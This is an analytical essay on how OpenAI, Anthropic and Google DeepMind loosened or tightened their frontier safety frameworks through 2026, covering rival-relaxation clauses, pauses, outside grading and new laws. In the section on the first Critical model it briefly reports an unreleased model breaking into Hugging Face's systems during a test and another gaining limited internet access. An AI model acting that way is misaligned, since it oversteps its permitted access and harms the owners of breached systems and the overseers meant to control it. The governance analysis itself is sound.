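In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) still listed its original limits as current in a report on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit. Two months later it replaced them:

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Risk must be "medium" or lower once safeguards are in place | A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
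| Developing it further | Risk must be "high" or lower once safeguards are in place | Development of a Critical model stops until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Handled outside the framework |
| Nuclear weapons | Tracked | A subject for research |
| Critical level for cyberattacks | Includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in all software | Includes doing so in many well-protected critical systems |
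| Critical level for AI research | Includes doing AI research with full autonomy | A superhuman AI researcher, or progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors will check the test results | Outsiders test a model if OpenAI thinks it necessary and feasible |
| Careless rivals | No provision | OpenAI may lower its safeguards |

Some of these changes made the rules stricter. For instance, a model can reach the new Critical level for cyberattacks without being able to break into all software. Weakening the duty to use auditors clearly loosened the rules. The effect of the new release standard is harder to judge. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post from the time, calls the standard for High models "super vague". The old scores were easier to state, but they also rested on OpenAI's own judgement, and OpenAI had called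 its first thresholds speculative.

OpenAI said it was concentrating on the most severe risks. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that it no longer counted mass manipulation among them. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed solutions from society as a whole. Its recent models had scored "medium" for persuasion, and the old rule would have blocked the release of any model that scored one level higher.

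OpenAI also introduced the new release standard shortly before it mattered. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI recalls that its models were approaching the High level for biology in June 2025, two months after the revision. A company that wants to avoid a rule would change it at about that point, but so would an honest company, because it learns most about its tests and safeguards when a model comes close to a threshold.

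### Changes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The other two companies' documents show a similar mixture:

| Revision | Before | After | When the old rule would have applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model | Show that a new model does not need ASL-4 protection | About seven months later, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A list of dangerous capability levels, with few details on security | A recommended security level for each, but adoption may depend on what rivals do | Before Google reported that a model was near one of the levels |
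| Anthropic, May 2025 | ASL-3 security must guard against theft by employees | It need not stop sophisticated insiders | Eight days later |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No level for manipulation, and safety reviews before release | A level for harmful manipulation, and reviews before some large internal uses too | The change added duties |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Stop training if the required safeguards are not ready | Publish safety plans and regular risk reports, and delay only in narrower circumstances | As tests were becoming less able to rule out the next danger level |

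The May 2025 change looks worst, because Anthropic narrowed the security standard about a week before it first had to comply. The February 2026 change matters more, because it removed the promise that had made the policy famous. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, the world could end up less safe. It also said that no company acting alone could provide some of the protections for the higher levels. Both points are plausible, but they were almost as plausible in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise.

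Google DeepMind started tracking manipulation five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Both companies had access to much the same research, so neither decision followed from the evidence alone.

### Permission to follow a careless rival

All three companies have kept some freedom to relax their safety rules if a competitor does. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed this only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless development of AI. By October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections, because the risk Anthropic added would then be small. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the risk publicly and press the American government to act.

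OpenAI's version has more conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that a rival has released or developed a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must then judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival.

The last condition prevents a complete race to the bottom, because two companies cannot each be more careful than the other. But it lets the least careful developer determine how far everyone else can lower their safeguards. If safeguards run from 0 to 10 and a reckless company chooses 2, a company at 8 could drop to 3 and still meet the condition. The company also judges for itself whether doing so increases the overall risk. A regulator could keep the clause but give that judgement to someone who gains nothing from the release.

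### The first Critical model

OpenAI's 2023 framework describes a hypothetical case in which staff forecast that a new model will reach the Critical level for cyberattacks within six months. In this scenario, OpenAI stops developing the model until safeguards have reduced the risk, and an outside auditor confirms the result.

The real case gave much less warning. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. A few weeks later, OpenAI realised that a different model, Astra, might be Critical:

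| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, and paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and promised to revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back |
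| 1 September | Classed Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one gained limited internet access |
| 18 November | Described a new system of safety reviews |

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI halted only part of the work. Whether this complied depends on when OpenAI had specified the safeguards, which it was still strengthening in the same days that it discovered it might need them. In 2025 it had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, still only promised the revision.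 Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, which relays an interview with Axios, describes the rewriting as under way.

OpenAI therefore reached the most dangerous level in its own rules before it had finished writing the rules for that level. It then judged by itself, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that its new safeguards were sufficient. It published its *Safety overview* (2026) with the release two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning.

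Still, the company took the two-week pause though no law required it, and it estimated that the new requirements had delayed its research. It also estimated that the extra monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

OpenAI has also extended its checks to an earlier stage. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced run of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results). OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a rule. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes reviews before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and the board's committee oversees them. A firmer rule would specify which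 decisions the group must review.

OpenAI was able to change its practice within weeks because the people who noticed the problem could also change the rule. The written framework took longer to change, and outsiders can check a company only against what it has written down.

Some other delays in 2026 were not voluntary, so they are not evidence of the companies' good character. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

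### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that it would wait longer if January was too soon.

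Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research would continue, and that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and was moving more than 100 others. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

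In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of its length. A small effect is unsurprising, because the company's research continues during such a delay and its rivals do not stop. The delay could still be worthwhile if it makes Anthropic's next model safer.

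Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for training or will see when training begins. Anthropic had already told investors, in a share prospectus filed on 26 October, that it was delaying pretraining for more than a month. Tech Trenches concedes that this makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But the filing also shows that the decision was at least a month old when Amodei presented it as part of a programme for slowing down.

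Amodei wants the law to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance its successors. Anthropic's 14 days are roughly a sixth to a quarter of that. The difference gives a rough idea of how cautious a company thinks it can be on its own. Each company may do better by racing whatever the others do, although all of them might prefer that everyone slow down, a problem that *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) names in its title. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. The companies may find it hard to agree. OpenAI has since said that it will work on common standards for deciding when development should slow or stop.

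### How outsiders grade the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52 percent. The scores are low partly because the criteria come from older industries that have had decades to develop their methods. The scores measure only what companies have written, so a company could score well with a precise framework that it ignores.

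The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* also covers conduct. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using published material and companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five received a D or D−, and no company scored above a D for its plans to control far more capable AI. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, but it publishes its indicators, so readers can assess individual grades for themselves.

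It is harder to grade whether companies keep their commitments than how the commitments are worded. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) compared the public conduct of 16 companies with promises they made in 2023. The companies scored just over half of the available points on average, but only 17 percent for protecting model weights. That low score could reflect undisclosed security measures as much as missing ones, because companies have good reasons to keep their security secret.

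Vague wording can prevent outsiders from judging whether a company has broken its own safety rules. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its safety framework, and therefore California law, by releasing the model without the required protections against misaligned behaviour. The framework lists such protections for large internal uses of High models, but beside that entry it describes the danger as arising "in conjunction with" an ability to act alone for long periods. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the protections were required only for models with both abilities. The text offers support for either reading.

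### What the law adds

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice impose related duties. A company can still loosen its rules, but it takes a legal risk if it does so without disclosing the change or if it ignores the current version.

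Companies have responded by writing a separate document for legal compliance. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets Californian and European requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework for its own approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic has also written a separate framework for SB 53. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic submitted one version for the law and kept another "for real".

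Separate voluntary and legal documents can be useful, since a company may experiment more freely with rules that nobody can sue it for breaking. But the legal document may contain only promises that are easy to keep. An auditor should compare the two and ask the company to explain every duty that appears only in the voluntary one.

### Learning or yielding to competition?

Critics see the revisions as retreats. Anthropic dropped its firmest promise when keeping it might have meant stopping, and OpenAI weakened its duty to use auditors. Both companies were competing for customers and investors at the time.

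*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky 2024) gives the best defence of frequent revision. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, argues that mature risk management could take decades to develop, so companies should publish rough rules early, try them, and correct what does not work. He suggests that critics pay less attention to missing rigour and more to how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions they list. OpenAI does poorly on the second test. It listed the Critical standard as unfinished in April 2025 and was still revising its framework 16 months later, when it needed that standard. The pauses of 2026 are better evidence for the defenders of frequent revision, because companies accepted delays that no law imposed.

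Counting how often companies loosen or tighten their rules will not settle the dispute. Suppose a company that is learning loosens its rules in 50% of its revisions, while one that is yielding to competition does so in 80%. Three loosenings in a row would favour competition as the explanation by (0.8 ÷ 0.5)³, or about 4 to 1, but a single tightening would reduce this to about 1.6 to 1. The real records contain changes in both directions, and many revisions loosen one rule while tightening another.

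Internal records would be far more informative. If a company had learned that a rule was useless, its files should contain test results or studies from before the change, and its safety staff should have supported the revision. If competition was the reason, the request to change the rule would probably have come from a product team shortly before a release. Evaluators with the same access as employees could find out which it was. Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators, although thezvi thinks companies have not yet given them the full access they promised.

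Anthropic could make its delay a good test by publishing now what it must achieve before pretraining starts and letting outside evaluators check in January whether it has. Otherwise, outsiders will not be able to tell whether training began because the safety work was finished or because Anthropic could not wait any longer.
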